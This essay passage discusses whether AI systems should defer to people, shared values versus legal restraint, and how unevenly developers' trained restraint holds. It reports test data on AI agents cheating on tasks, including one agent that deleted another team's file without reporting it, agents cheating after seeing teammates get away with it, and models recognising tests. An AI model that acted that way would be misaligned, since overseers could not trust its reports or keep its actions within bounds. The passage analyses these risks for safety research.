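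People may remain better than the AI at judging what they want long after it has become the better engineer. High stakes also favor deference. In the example, the AI would let people decide if the harm from a mistake were more than about 52 instead of 10, and a mistake that nobody could undo might do far more harm than that. But the argument works only for an AI that already aims at what people want, so developers would still have to instill that aim. They could instead train an AI to accept correction for its own sake, whatever it thought of people's judgment. The AI would then not have to calculate whether to defer, but developers would still have to find out whether the training had worked.

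### Shared values or trade under law

Hanson would rather AIs obey the law than share human values. But if people could choose between the two, shared values would be worth much more. Trade gives people only what they can pay for, whereas an AI that shared their values would look for ways to help those who had nothing to sell, just as most children get far more from their parents than they could buy.

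It is hard to know whether an AI shares those values. A tenant can easily find out whether a landlord has returned the deposit, but not whether the landlord cares about the tenant's interests. Judging an AI's values is even harder when it is much more intelligent than the people judging it, because they often couldn't predict its actions even if its aims were good. The developer may have some idea of what it trained, but everyone else has to trust the developer's competence and good intentions as well as the AI. With a simple rule, outsiders can check for themselves whether the AI follows it. People already treat large companies this way. They seldom care whether a paint manufacturer values clean rivers, as long as it faces heavy fines for polluting them.

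If one AI quickly became stronger than everyone else combined, only its developer would have had any influence over it, and its values would matter more than any law. If many AIs improved gradually and none became stronger than society as a whole, law could provide most of the restraint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will keep protecting people from violence when AIs hold most of the hard power. Hanson also expects AIs to have fairly human values because developers will design them to fill human roles. Carlsmith is right that this is underargued, since a system can learn to do a job well without sharing its colleagues' values.

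### How uneven trained restraint is now

Developers already train restraint into their models, with very different results. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models and the two at the bottom come from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

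| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The figures are too uncertain to rank models with similar scores. Faisal's range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, a difference too large to be due to chance. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which is some evidence that restraint doesn't have to weaken as models improve.

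An agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day and cheated at the lowest rate in the table would still cheat about eight times a day. A business might accept that rate for routine work, but it would be far too high for an AI that could do irreparable damage the first time its restraint failed.

Restraint in one setting also says little about another. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it, so a group of agents with good individual scores could behave badly together. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognize that it is taking a test. (Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

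All these models ran under the control of people who could shut them down, so their scores don't show how they would behave if nobody could. Developers can experiment on weaker systems repeatedly and correct what goes wrong. If an AI is more powerful than its developers, they may discover a flaw in its aims too late to retrain it.
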